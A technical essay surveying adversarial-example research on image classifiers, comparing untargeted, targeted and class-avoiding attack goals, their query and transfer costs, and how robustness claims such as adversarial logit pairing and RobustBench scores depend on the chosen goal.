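FilterFool, the attack by Shamsabadi and colleagues, trains a small network to alter a photograph so that it looks as if someone had applied an ordinary filter, such as sharpening or brightening. The loss is the sum of the positive logits in the avoided group minus the highest logit outside it. The altered tank's three military classes have logits of 2.0, 3.1 and 1.2, and its best acceptable class, lorry, has 2.6, so the loss is 6.3 − 2.6 = 3.7. The attack would keep lowering the logits for tank and self-propelled gun even though only armoured vehicle has a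 higher logit than lorry.

That extra effort doesn't help if the aim is the smallest change, but it pushes the true class much farther down the ranking. On ResNet-50, the true class was among the top five for 69.3% of images after DeepFool and for only 2.6% after a sharpening version of FilterFool. FilterFool moved the prediction out of the original group on practically every image, but its changes are larger than those of DeepFool or BIM, and it does not search for the minimal distance.

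Some sets of classes are grouped by something other than appearance. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe attacks meant to protect privacy, which treat 60 of a scene classifier's 365 labels as private and alter a photograph so that the classifier gives it one of the other 305. Scenes with private and public labels may look alike, so avoiding the private labels could require almost no change to some images.

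### A robustness measure for groups

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, start from attackers who care about both the original class and the new one. One such attacker wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly and can alter speed-limit signs and the signs that end a limit. A change succeeds if the car reads the sign as an order to stop or as a limit no more than half the real one. Of the 43 classes in GTSRB, their traffic-sign dataset, three meet the attacker's goal for a 20 km/h sign and seven for a 120 km/h sign.

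In the terms used here, each source class $s$ in a set $S$ has its own acceptable set $T_s$. The group-based robustness of a network is the probability that the attack fails within the budget on a random input from those classes:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \Pr\big[\text{the attack finds an } x' \text{ with } C(x') \in T_s\big].$$

Untargeted and targeted robustness are special cases of robustness to class-avoiding attacks. The avoided set for the 120 km/h sign has 36 classes, so this goal is much closer to a targeted attack than the goal in the tank example is.

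The attacks by Kwon and colleagues, Shamsabadi and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all fit the definition and came before the framework of Lin and colleagues, who write that they knew of no earlier attack with a goal other than the untargeted and targeted ones. Their framework adds the restriction to certain source classes, and goals that need several inputs at once. In their main example of such a goal, burglars can open a bank vault only if a face recognition system identifies them as several different members of staff. The images succeed or fail together, so no single image has a minimal distance for the goal.

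For each of several architectures and for both L2 and L∞ budgets, Lin and colleagues trained 100 traffic-sign networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Within each set of 100, the correlation of group-based robustness with accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness was always between −0.4 and 0.4. Someone choosing among such networks would therefore learn little about the risk of sudden braking from the usual scores. The measures may still be related in general, because networks trained in the same way differ little in untargeted robustness, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

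### Aiming at many classes at once

To measure group-based robustness, Lin and colleagues try every acceptable class in turn, which takes $|T|$ times as long as a single attack. They propose two losses that need only one search. Both ignore an avoided class once the acceptable one is ahead of it, and leaving out a tiny constant they are

$$\ell_{\text{MDMAX}} = \sum_{i \notin T} \max\Big(0,\; Z_i - \max_{t \in T} Z_t\Big),$$

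$$\ell_{\text{MDMUL}} = \sum_{t \in T} \ln \sum_{i \notin T} \max(0,\; Z_i - Z_t).$$

MDMAX adds up the leads of all the avoided classes that are ahead of the best acceptable class. For the altered tank, only armoured vehicle is ahead of lorry, so the loss is 0.5, the same as the set-based margin. If tank's logit were 2.9 instead of 2.0, the set-based margin would still be 0.5, but MDMAX would be 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the search would lower both classes' logits together.

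MDMUL pushes the input towards every acceptable class at once. Lorry trails the military classes by a total of 0.5. Bus, with a logit of 0.4, trails the three military classes by 1.6, 2.7 and 0.8, a total of 5.1. The loss is ln 0.5 + ln 5.1 ≈ 0.94, and it falls to minus infinity as soon as either total reaches zero. Because of the logarithm, a class gets a stronger push the closer it is to overtaking the military classes. At this point, the loss falls at a rate of 2 per unit increase in lorry's logit and about 0.6 per unit increase in bus's. The search therefore moves mainly towards lorry, but it can still end at bus.

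On ImageNet with 50 acceptable classes, an L2 attack on ten images took 279 seconds when it tried each of them and 5.1 seconds with MDMAX. The table shows each new loss's success rate as a multiple of the rate from trying every acceptable class and of the rate from trying one at random. PubFig is a set of photographs of 60 people.

| Dataset | Acceptable classes | Compared with trying every class | Compared with one random class |
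|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 3 to 7 | 0.62 to 1.04 | 1.04 to 2.56 |
| PubFig | 10 to 50 | 0.30 to 1.21 | 1.19 to 6.22 |
| ImageNet | 10 to 50 | 0.62 to 1.15 | 7.37 to 41.53 |

Lin and colleagues call the quick attack's success rates comparable to those of the exhaustive search. At the low end of the range, though, the quick attack found only 30% as many successes, so a tester who relied on it would greatly overestimate the network's robustness. In some cases the quick attack found more successes than the exhaustive search, which means the exhaustive search also misses some changes that work.

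The paper's best-known figure, a saving of up to 99%, comes from a separate idea for the bank vault. With many burglars and many members of staff, most pairings won't work, so it helps to try the promising ones first. Lin and colleagues score each pairing in three ways:

- by how often attacks between those two classes worked on a separate set of images
- by how far the target's logit trails in the unaltered image
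- by how far it trails after one step of the attack

Using the best of these scores or a combination, the burglars needed 12% to 49% as many attempts on PubFig as with random pairings. On ImageNet, where object classes stood in for people, they needed 0.8% to 4.5% as many under L2 and 1.3% to 9.4% under L∞. The saving of 99% is the best case under L2. It refers only to the number of full attacks launched, excluding the work of scoring the pairings. The baseline is random pairing, although the abstract calls it "brute-force search".

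### Training against the mistakes that matter

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to classify every attacked image correctly. Lin and colleagues set a weaker goal that allows some mistakes. For example, a bank's face recognition system could mistake a burglar who has altered their face for another burglar, as long as it didn't mistake them for staff.

Each training batch has two parts. On unaltered images from all classes, the network learns the right answers in the usual way. On attacked images from the source classes, the training loss is

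$$\kappa \sum_{t \in T} \max\Big(0,\; Z_t - \max_{i \notin T} Z_i\Big),$$

again without the tiny constant, where $\kappa$ sets how much this part counts. The loss is positive only if some member of staff outscores everyone else, so it makes no difference to the loss which burglar comes first.

The test used PubFig, with four random selections of five burglars and five staff, and the burglars had to impersonate three different members of staff. The attacks changed only a region shaped like spectacle frames, with no limit on the L2 distance. The table shows robustness when one burglar may impersonate several people.

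| Choice of groups | Existing defence | Existing defence, one more round of training | Group-based defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The largest reported improvement, 3.52 times, is for the first choice and compares 0.89 for the group-based defence with 0.25 for a baseline that had one less round of training. The baseline with equal training reached 0.31, which makes the improvement about 2.9 times. For the fourth choice the improvement is only 1.2 times, partly because the existing defence was already fairly robust there.

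Average accuracy on unaltered faces stayed at 98% to 99%. Accuracy on staff faces fell from 95% to 92% in the first case, but there were only 38 test pictures, so the difference may be due to chance. The main limitation is that the bank must name the burglars and the staff in advance and train a network for that choice. The training loss does nothing to make it harder for an attacker to pass for another burglar, so the untargeted distance could even shrink.

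### The measurement that is missing

None of this work reports how the minimal distance grows as the attacker avoids more classes on the same network and images. The closest evidence is from Lin and colleagues, who varied the number of acceptable classes from 10 to 50. On both PubFig and ImageNet, the success rate of the exhaustive search rose with the number of acceptable classes, while the rate for one random target stayed about the same. We should expect this if the nearest acceptable class determines the distance. But Lin and colleagues measured success rates at a fixed limit on the change and chose the acceptable classes at random, so their results don't show how far an input must move to avoid the classes that look most like the source.

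Published averages do put limits on the answer for CIFAR-10. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the mean L2 distance was 0.209 to the easiest wrong class, 0.392 to a random one and 0.546 to the hardest. If 0.392 is the average over all nine wrong classes, the seven between the easiest and the hardest must average

$$\frac{9 \times 0.392 - 0.209 - 0.546}{7} \approx 0.396.$$

We don't know how these seven distances are spread, but they can't be below 0.209 or above 0.546. Working out the extreme cases gives a range for each kind of avoided set:

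| Wrong classes avoided | Mean L2 distance | Compared with untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.209 | 1 |
| Four at random | 0.21 to 0.29 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| The four nearest | 0.28 to 0.54 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| The eight nearest | 0.546 | 2.6 |

Avoiding four random classes therefore adds at most 40% to the mean distance, while avoiding the four nearest adds at least 36%. An attacker who must turn a cat into something other than an animal has five wrong classes to avoid. Most of them are probably among the nearest, so the distance is likely to be closer to the third row than the second.

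To replace these ranges with measurements, an experimenter would need only the distance from every image to every wrong class, because these distances determine the distance for every avoided set. Carlini and Wagner already ran the necessary attacks on CIFAR-10. Anyone who kept the individual distances could calculate the average for all 511 kinds of goal per source class.

CIFAR-100 would be a better test, since it has 99 wrong classes for each image and its classes are already grouped in fives. ImageNet would be harder to use because of the computing time. At the speed Lin and colleagues report, running fixed-budget attacks on 1,000 images towards all 999 wrong classes would take one graphics card about six and a half days. A search for minimal distances would probably take longer.

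The experimenter would also need to keep search errors small. An attacker who avoids more classes has fewer searches to choose from, and so less chance that one happens to find a short distance. Search errors would therefore make the measured distance rise as the attacker avoided more classes, even if all the wrong classes were equally far away.

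## What each goal costs without access to the model's internals

The minimal distances are the same when the attacker can't compute gradients, but search errors are much larger, and their size depends on the goal. An attacker with a limited number of queries stops at a distance larger than the minimum, often many times larger for a targeted attack.

### Where a label-only search can start

A label-only search such as the Boundary Attack has to start from an input whose label already meets the attacker's goal. For untargeted attacks, Brendel and colleagues start from an image of random noise, and draw another if the network assigns it to the source class. For targeted attacks, they start from an image that the network already assigns to the target class.

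Static is a poor starting point for most targeted attacks because a network may assign nearly all of it to the same class. VGG16 labels nearly all static "doormat", so an attacker can start from static if the goal is "anything but a cat" or "doormat", but for hardly any other target. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) write in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* that reaching a chosen class by adding random noise is almost impossible.

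They also explain why the targeted search is slower. Their untargeted attack starts near the original, where the boundary is almost flat, so an estimate of its direction at one point also holds for nearby points. Four or fewer rounds of estimation were enough for each of 250 images. A photograph of the target class can be far from the original, and the boundary is not flat over that distance, so the attacker has to keep estimating its direction.

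The starting photograph also affects the result. In one test, a picture of a school bus was altered to be classified as each of three target classes, using three starting photographs per class. After about 100,000 queries, the largest final L2 distance within each class was 1.2 to 1.6 times the smallest. Since the minimal distance to a class doesn't depend on the starting photograph, these differences are search error. Starting closer didn't reliably help, and for "sunflower" the farthest photograph gave the smallest final distance.

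Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how much an example of the target class helps. They chose a target class at random, then moved every value of the original image by the same amount, up where a second image was brighter and down where it was darker. They increased the amount from 0 to 1 and checked whether the network ever gave the target class.

| Dataset | Second image from another class | Second image from the target class |
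|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

An attacker without an example of the target class has a fair chance of finding that class by luck when there are ten classes, but with 1,000 classes, having an example makes success about 20 times as likely. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper also reports that testing a single point on each such path found the target 47% of the time on ImageNet. A single point shouldn't succeed more often than the whole path unless the two tests treated invalid pixel values differently.

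### Distances after equal numbers of queries

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) replaced the Boundary Attack's random walk with an estimate of the boundary's direction. The attack starts at a point on the boundary and tries about 100 tiny random steps, with more in later rounds. It adds up the steps that get an acceptable answer and subtracts the rest. The total points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack moves in that direction, returns towards the original input until it meets the boundary again, and repeats.

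Both attacks used the same numbers of queries for each goal. The table gives the median L2 distance for the untargeted goal, then for a random target, with the ratio in brackets.

| Dataset and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 6.14, 5.41 (0.9) | 5.45, 5.38 (1.0) | 1.50, 1.98 (1.3) |
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 2.46, 3.26 (1.3) | 1.67, 2.24 (1.3) | 1.48, 1.96 (1.3) |
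| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78, 7.83 (2.8) | 2.34, 5.91 (2.5) | 0.27, 0.59 (2.2) |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56, 2.53 (4.5) | 0.21, 0.41 (2.0) | 0.13, 0.21 (1.6) |
| CIFAR-100, Boundary Attack | 1.34, 9.30 (6.9) | 1.12, 7.40 (6.6) | 0.10, 1.61 (16) |
| CIFAR-100, HopSkipJump | 0.20, 6.12 (31) | 0.08, 0.92 (12) | 0.06, 0.29 (4.8) |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.9, 87.5 (2.4) | 32.0, 82.9 (2.6) | 2.71, 40.9 (15) |
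| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75, 72.0 (7.4) | 2.30, 38.8 (17) | 0.84, 10.95 (13) |

The ratio of targeted to untargeted distance depends heavily on when the attacker stops. On CIFAR-100, HopSkipJump's ratio falls from 31 to 4.8 as the targeted search catches up. On ImageNet it first rises, because the untargeted search gets close to the original while the targeted one is still far away. In the Boundary Attack's first MNIST result, the untargeted distance is larger than the targeted one, probably because the untargeted search starts from static, which brightens the black background and so is farther from a digit than another digit is.

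On ImageNet, most of the extra distance for targeted attacks must come from the search failing to find the closest adversarial example. After 20,000 queries the targeted distance is about 10 larger than the untargeted one, yet with full access to the model Carlini and Wagner needed a change of only 0.96 to reach a random class. They attacked a different network, but that can hardly explain a tenfold difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that a search starting from an arbitrary photograph of the target class may get trapped in a bad local minimum. Their attack was still improving at 25,000 queries.

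With enough queries, limited access no longer seems to affect the ratio of targeted to untargeted distances. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack until it stopped improving, which took about 1.2 million queries per image for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet network. Converted to L2, their targeted distances were 1.3 times the untargeted ones on MNIST, 2.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 times on ImageNet. The smallest distances from the gradient-based attacks in the same paper give ratios of 1.5, 2.3 and 5.5.

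Few attackers can make a million queries. GuidedRay, from September 2026, is designed to use at most 5,000. Yuan and colleagues report how often it succeeds within a fixed L∞ limit, but they set a larger limit for targeted attacks, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Dataset | Untargeted success (limit) | Targeted success (limit) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.6% (0.01) | 81.0% (0.03) |
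| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% (0.01) | 30.4% (0.03) |
| ImageNet | 93.9% (0.03) | 40.2% (0.2) |

On CIFAR-10, the larger limit may entirely explain the higher targeted success rate. On the other two datasets, the targeted attack succeeded much less often than the untargeted one, even though it could change the image three to seven times as much. The gap was even wider for RayS, an older attack that uses no example of the target class. On ImageNet, RayS succeeded on 93.4% of images when untargeted and on none when targeted.

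Targeted attacks use many of their queries before they can start reducing the change to the image. GuidedRay failed to find any path to the target for 58% of ImageNet images when given one example photograph and 10,000 queries, and for 25% when given ten photographs. Using thirty photographs raised the success rate at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

### Where an avoidance search could start

Brendel and colleagues note that the Boundary Attack works with almost any test of success, provided the attacker has one input that passes it. HopSkipJump also needs only a yes-or-no result at each step. An attacker who wants to avoid a set of classes can therefore keep either algorithm and test whether the predicted class is outside that set.

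An attacker who wants VGG16 to classify a photograph of a beagle as anything but a dog can start from random noise, which the model labels a doormat. HopSkipJump's untargeted version blends noise into the original until the label changes. To avoid every dog class, the attacker would have to keep adding noise past any other breeds until the label was no longer a dog, so the search might start farther from the original than an untargeted one.

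If the network classifies static as one of the avoided classes, the attacker can use a photograph from any acceptable class instead. Such a photograph is easier to find than one from a particular class, and the attacker has many to choose from.

But a search from a valid start may not reach the nearest part of the boundary. In the four-class example, an attacker avoiding P can start in Q or R. A search from Q would tend to stop at a distance of 3, and one from R at 2.5. So it makes sense to try starts from several acceptable classes, although this leaves fewer queries for each.

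Example images from the acceptable classes become more important as the number of those classes shrinks. In the GuidedRay test on ImageNet, a path based on an image from a non-target class reached a random target 0.5% of the time, so it would reach any of ten randomly chosen acceptable classes at most about 5% of the time.

### Committing to a class when scores are visible

An attacker who sees scores can tell whether a step helped before the predicted class changes, so the search can start at the original image. The choice of goal still affects how efficiently the search uses queries. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (May 2026) examines untargeted attacks that only lower the probability of the true class. This objective doesn't determine which other class gains the lost probability. The paper argues that the probability spreads over many classes and that the search drifts between them, wasting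 queries on classes it never reaches.

The proposed remedy is to run the untargeted attack for a few steps, then pick the highest-scoring wrong class and target it for the rest of the attack. Any wrong answer still counts as a success. Switching to a fixed target after 5 steps worked about as well as switching after 500.

The tests used 100 ImageNet photographs per network, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and up to 10,000 steps. The table shows success rates on ResNet-50, where the gains were largest. SimBA changes the image along one preset pattern at a time, and Square Attack changes random squares.

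| Method of choosing a class | SimBA | Square Attack with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary untargeted attack) | 43% | 81% |
| Leading wrong class after a few steps | 70% | 94% |
| Class that the untargeted attack eventually reaches | 70% | 95% |
| Random wrong class | 14% | 53% |

Committing to a class thus helps only if the class is a good one. The class that scores second on the unaltered photograph is nearly always good enough. In a run with a larger budget, SimBA reached 79% by aiming at that class from the first step, compared with 80% for the full method.

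The method doesn't help attacks that already track the highest-scoring wrong class. Square Attack normally does this by using the margin between logits as its loss, and with that loss it succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without early commitment. Bandits, a third attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, did slightly worse with early commitment.

The paper argues that switching to the margin loss isn't always possible, because it requires logits at every step. However, the attacker can recover the margin from probabilities:

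$$Z_s - Z_k = \ln\frac{p_s}{p_k}.$$

For the photograph with probabilities of 70.6% for cat and 28.7% for dog, this gives ln(0.706/0.287) ≈ 0.9, which is the original margin. Committing early is therefore most useful when the system hides or heavily rounds the scores needed to compute the margin.

### Changes made on one model and tried on another

An attacker can also avoid queries altogether by building the change on their own model and hoping it works on someone else's. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested this on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted changes made on one network fooled a second network 61% to 95% of the time, but the changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 brightness steps. Targeted changes made with the methods of the time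 almost never produced the chosen class on a second network, although building them on several networks at once helped considerably.

An untargeted change made on one model transfers to a second more easily than a targeted one, because any wrong answer from the second model counts, even if it differs from the first model's. Attackers usually allow an L∞ change of 16/255, about 16 times what Carlini and Wagner needed to reach the easiest ImageNet class with full access. A change that large can go far past the first model's decision boundary, so it has a good chance of crossing the second model's boundary too. A targeted change has to end in the region that the second model assigns to the target class, and going farther in the same direction may miss that region.

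Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks are nearly at right angles, so the direction that most helps an attack on one network does little on another. According to *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025), an untargeted attack can succeed by disrupting the network's internal features of the original image, while a targeted attack has to produce features of the chosen class.

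Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested both goals on 1,000 images with changes of up to 16/255. They made the changes on ResNet-50, using 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Averaging their results over the seven other undefended networks gives these success rates for five methods that vary the image during the attack, each tested with both goals:

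| Method and how it varies the image | Any wrong class | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| STM, restyling | 79% | 15% |
| DeCoWA, warping | 82% | 26% |
| BSR, shuffling and rotating blocks | 84% | 27% |
| L2T, a learned mix of transformations | 85% | 78% |
| OPS, transformations and random changes | 96% | 24% |

Four of the five methods reached the target on nearly every image when tested on ResNet-50 itself, so their low targeted rates come from transferring the images to another network. A better method, L2T, can close most of the gap, at least on undefended networks.

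An adversarially trained network misclassified 45% to 61% of images under the same five methods. But it also misclassified nearly 40% under the weakest attacks in the benchmark, which suggests that it already got many of the images wrong without an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends counting only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Existing mistakes rarely inflate a targeted success rate, because the wrong answer would have to match the chosen class. Four of the methods produced the chosen class on at most 0.2% of images. The fifth, OPS, has a reported targeted rate of 45%, which is hard to explain because it is higher than the rate for OPS on any of the seven undefended networks.

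Smaller budgets make targeted transfer even harder. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports targeted success rates of nearly 0% for most attacks at a budget of 4/255. It therefore recommends testing untargeted transfer at 4/255 and targeted transfer at 16/255.

Reaching a chosen class is also difficult when the attacker's model was trained on different classes. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a generator of changes on ImageNet and used it on CIFAR-10 networks, targeting each class in turn. It succeeded 9% to 13% of the time. A change that always produced the same class, whatever the target, would score 10% on this test. Used as an untargeted attack, that change could succeed on every image outside that class.

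## Which goal a robustness claim should name

The developer of the adversarially trained network in the transfer tests could truthfully report that most of the attacks fool it about half the time or hardly ever, depending on the attacker's goal.

### Stronger attacks and stronger defences

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones and leave them out of their study. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye agree that untargeted attacks are less powerful, but add that a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks.

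Both statements are true because an attacker and a defender make opposite claims. The attacker claims that some small change produces an answer in $T$. A change that produces "bus" also succeeds for any larger set that includes "bus", so the attacker's claim is strongest when $T$ is small. The defender claims that no small change produces an answer in $T$. If no small change produces any wrong class, then none produces a class from a smaller selection of them, so the defender's claim is strongest when $T$ is large.

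In terms of distances, a radius $r$ around an input is safe for a goal if $r < d_T(x)$. The untargeted distance is never larger than the distance for any other goal, so

$$r < d_{\text{untargeted}}(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; r < d_T(x) \quad \text{for every } T \text{ that leaves out the source class.}$$

A radius that is safe against untargeted attack is therefore safe against all three goals. A radius that is safe against an attacker who targets or avoids a particular class may not be safe against an untargeted one. In the four-class example, a radius of 2 is safe against an attacker who targets Q (distance 3) or avoids P (distance 2.5), but an untargeted attacker succeeds at distance 1.

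A tester could get the untargeted guarantee from targeted ones by covering every wrong class, but most targeted tests try only one class per image. Suppose $m$ of the $N$ wrong classes are within reach of an image at a given budget. A perfect search for a random target succeeds with probability $m/N$, while a perfect untargeted search succeeds whenever $m$ is at least 1. If every ImageNet picture has five of its 999 wrong classes within reach, the success rate is 0.5% for random targets and 100% for the untargeted goal. If instead one picture in 200 has all 999 within reach and the rest have none, both rates are 0.5%. A random-target rate of $p$ therefore implies only that the untargeted rate is between $p$ and $999p$ (or 100%, if that is lower).

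### What each test counts

The main argument for untargeted testing is that it covers every error, including those nobody thought to list. This matters most to a tester who has no particular attacker in mind and wants to know the worst a system can do. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. A search for the worst case might find that failure, but not if the tester has already excluded the wrong class that the system outputs.

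The main argument against naming the untargeted goal is that it counts harmless confusions as successful attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give the example of a German shepherd classified as a Doberman. They test defences with untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they use targeted attacks with randomly chosen target classes.

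Some classes may even overlap. ImageNet has separate "sunglass" and "sunglasses" classes with very similar pictures. Suppose 10% of a test set belongs to pairs of labels that nobody could tell apart. Even an ideal network gets only half of these images right, so its accuracy is at most 95%. If it always picks the same label from each pair, it can keep that accuracy under attack. If its logits for the two labels are nearly equal, a tiny change flips the answer on the half it got right, and accuracy falls to 90%. This drop would look like a weakness to small changes, but it comes from the overlapping labels.

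Random targets mostly avoid this problem. With 1,000 classes, few random targets are closely related to the source class, so nearly every success is a gross error. Random targets are therefore useful for showing how powerful an attack is, but they are a poor test of a defence because a real attacker doesn't have to accept a random target.

An attack on the least likely class needs no random choice of target, and is usually harder than an attack on a randomly chosen class. An attacker who succeeds can probably reach most other classes too, but a failed attack is little evidence about whether nearer classes are out of reach. Networks are also awkward to compare this way, because the least likely class for the same image may differ between them, so they may be tested against different targets.

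Testing with an avoided set counts only the mistakes that matter, and it still lets the attacker choose among them. But someone has to define the set, and the score depends on how they do it. Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted ImageNet into 11 broad groups, while Kumano and colleagues used groups that average fewer than two classes, so the same network could get very different scores from the two. A developer who defined the set after seeing the results could also choose it so that the network's worst confusions don't count. Publishing the untargeted figure as well would reduce these problems, since true robustness for any avoided set is at least as high as untargeted robustness.

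### Matching the goal to the application

If there is a real attacker, the choice of test follows fairly directly from which inputs they would alter and which answers would help them.

| Attacker | Inputs they alter | Answers they accept | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a watch list | their own face | anyone off the list, or a rejection | avoidance |
| Impostor at a manager's safe | their own face | the manager | targeted |
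| Student who wants to see the gradebook | their own face | any teacher | avoidance |
| Malware author facing a two-class detector | malicious programs | benign | all three coincide |
| Malware author facing a detector that names the type of malware | malicious programs | benign | targeted |
| Vandal who wants cars to brake | speed-limit signs | stop signs and much lower limits | avoidance |

The student example comes from Lin and colleagues, whose group-based robustness covers all of these cases. An untargeted test of the school's system would count one student mistaken for another as a failure, even though that mistake would not give the student a teacher's access. A test that tried only one random teacher per student would miss students who could pass for a different teacher.

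Defenders against malware may care only about malware being classified as benign, not the reverse. An attack success rate averaged over both directions could then look low even if attacks in the direction that matters often succeed. Carlini and colleagues note that a malware author doesn't need to keep the change small, as long as the program still does its damage. The minimal distance under a norm may therefore be the wrong measure, whatever the attacker's goal.

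On road signs, Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars crash. A manufacturer might still test for the worst case, and a list of dangerous confusions is useful for that too, because reading a 120 km/h limit as 100 is a much smaller problem than reading it as a stop sign.

### The case of adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (March 2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow trained an ImageNet network on pairs of images, one original and one attacked, and penalised any difference between the two lists of logits. They reported 27.9% accuracy under attack with full access to the network, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence and 3.9% for their own version of adversarial training.

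All of these figures come from targeted attacks, with either a random class or the least likely class as the target. The abstract omits this, but in the body of the paper Kannan and colleagues explain that they followed the advice of Athalye and colleagues, who consider targeted attacks more meaningful on ImageNet because it has similar classes, such as dog breeds. However, Athalye and colleagues gave that advice for judging attacks. In the next sentence, they add that showing robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder task for a defender.

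Four months later, Engstrom and colleagues, including Athalye, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They used random targets, because only a targeted attack can refute a claim about targeted attacks, and also ran an untargeted attack for completeness. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) then tested a released network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Every figure in the table is for L∞ changes of up to 16/255.

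| Source | Network | Goal of the attack | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | unreleased, ImageNet | random or least likely class | up to 10 steps | 27.9% still correct |
| Engstrom and colleagues | released, ImageNet | random class | up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% still correct, 98.6% in the target class |
| Engstrom and colleagues | released, ImageNet | untargeted | up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% still correct |
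| Mosbach and colleagues | released, Tiny ImageNet | random class | 10 steps | 31.8% still correct |
| Mosbach and colleagues | released, Tiny ImageNet | random class | 400 steps, 100 random starts | 3.6% still correct |

The change of goal didn't cause the collapse, since random targets had already brought accuracy down to 0.6% and the untargeted attack removed only another half a percentage point. The length of the search seems to have mattered far more. Engstrom and colleagues found that raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code was enough to reduce accuracy significantly. On Tiny ImageNet, a longer search with more starting points cut the same network's accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6% with no change of goal.

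Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. So nobody has shown in these papers that the network behind the 27.9% figure falls to 0.6%.

The budget also helps explain why the goal made so little difference to the final numbers. On an ordinary ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L∞ change of about 1.5 brightness steps to reach a random class, and this budget allows 16. Whatever the goal, the success rate is near 100% when nearly every class is within reach and zero when none is. The goal matters most when only some classes are within reach, as would be the case with a partly successful defence.

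The goal did affect the scope of the claim. Even if the 27.9% had held up, it would not have measured how the network fared against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer. The goal also affected the training, because Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks there too. Engstrom and colleagues objected that this departs from ordinary adversarial training, which is untargeted. Mosbach and colleagues confirmed that training with untargeted attacks gave higher accuracy under attack, probably because it exposes the network to its nearest wrong classes.

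Logit pairing helped somewhat on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues ran untargeted attacks there at the same budget, and under the strongest one a network trained with logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a network with standard adversarial training. The 10.7% shouldn't be compared with the 3.6% on Tiny ImageNet, because the attack goals differ as well as the datasets.

### What current practice asks for

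The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists failing to state the attacker's goals as a severe flaw, one that can invalidate a whole evaluation. Among the checks that suit only some evaluations, it recommends running both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which type was used. It also recommends combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, so that a targeted attack can contribute to an untargeted figure.

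*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the best-known public leaderboard, reports robustness only for the untargeted goal. It defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. Leaving the input unchanged is also allowed, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure. The L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an L2 track on CIFAR-10 has a budget of 0.5.

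In July 2026, Bunzel, in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust networks on these four tracks. From the average accuracies that Bunzel gives, we can work out how many of the failures have anything to do with an attack:

| Track | Wrong before the attack | Wrong only under attack | Still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 12.5% | 34.1% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 8.2% | 15.4% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 33.4% | 34.5% | 32.1% |
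| ImageNet, L∞ | 26.9% | 26.4% | 46.7% |

On ImageNet, half of the average network's failures are mistakes it makes even on unaltered images. The defence causes some of these mistakes, since Bunzel finds that robust networks are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design.

The model tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with *RobustBench* have no entries newer than 2024. The best robust accuracies are 73.71% on CIFAR-10, 42.66% on CIFAR-100 (both under L∞) and 59.68% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network's accuracy on unaltered images is 78.62%, so attacks succeed on about 24% of the images it classifies correctly. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of these attacks change the predicted label from one dog breed to another.

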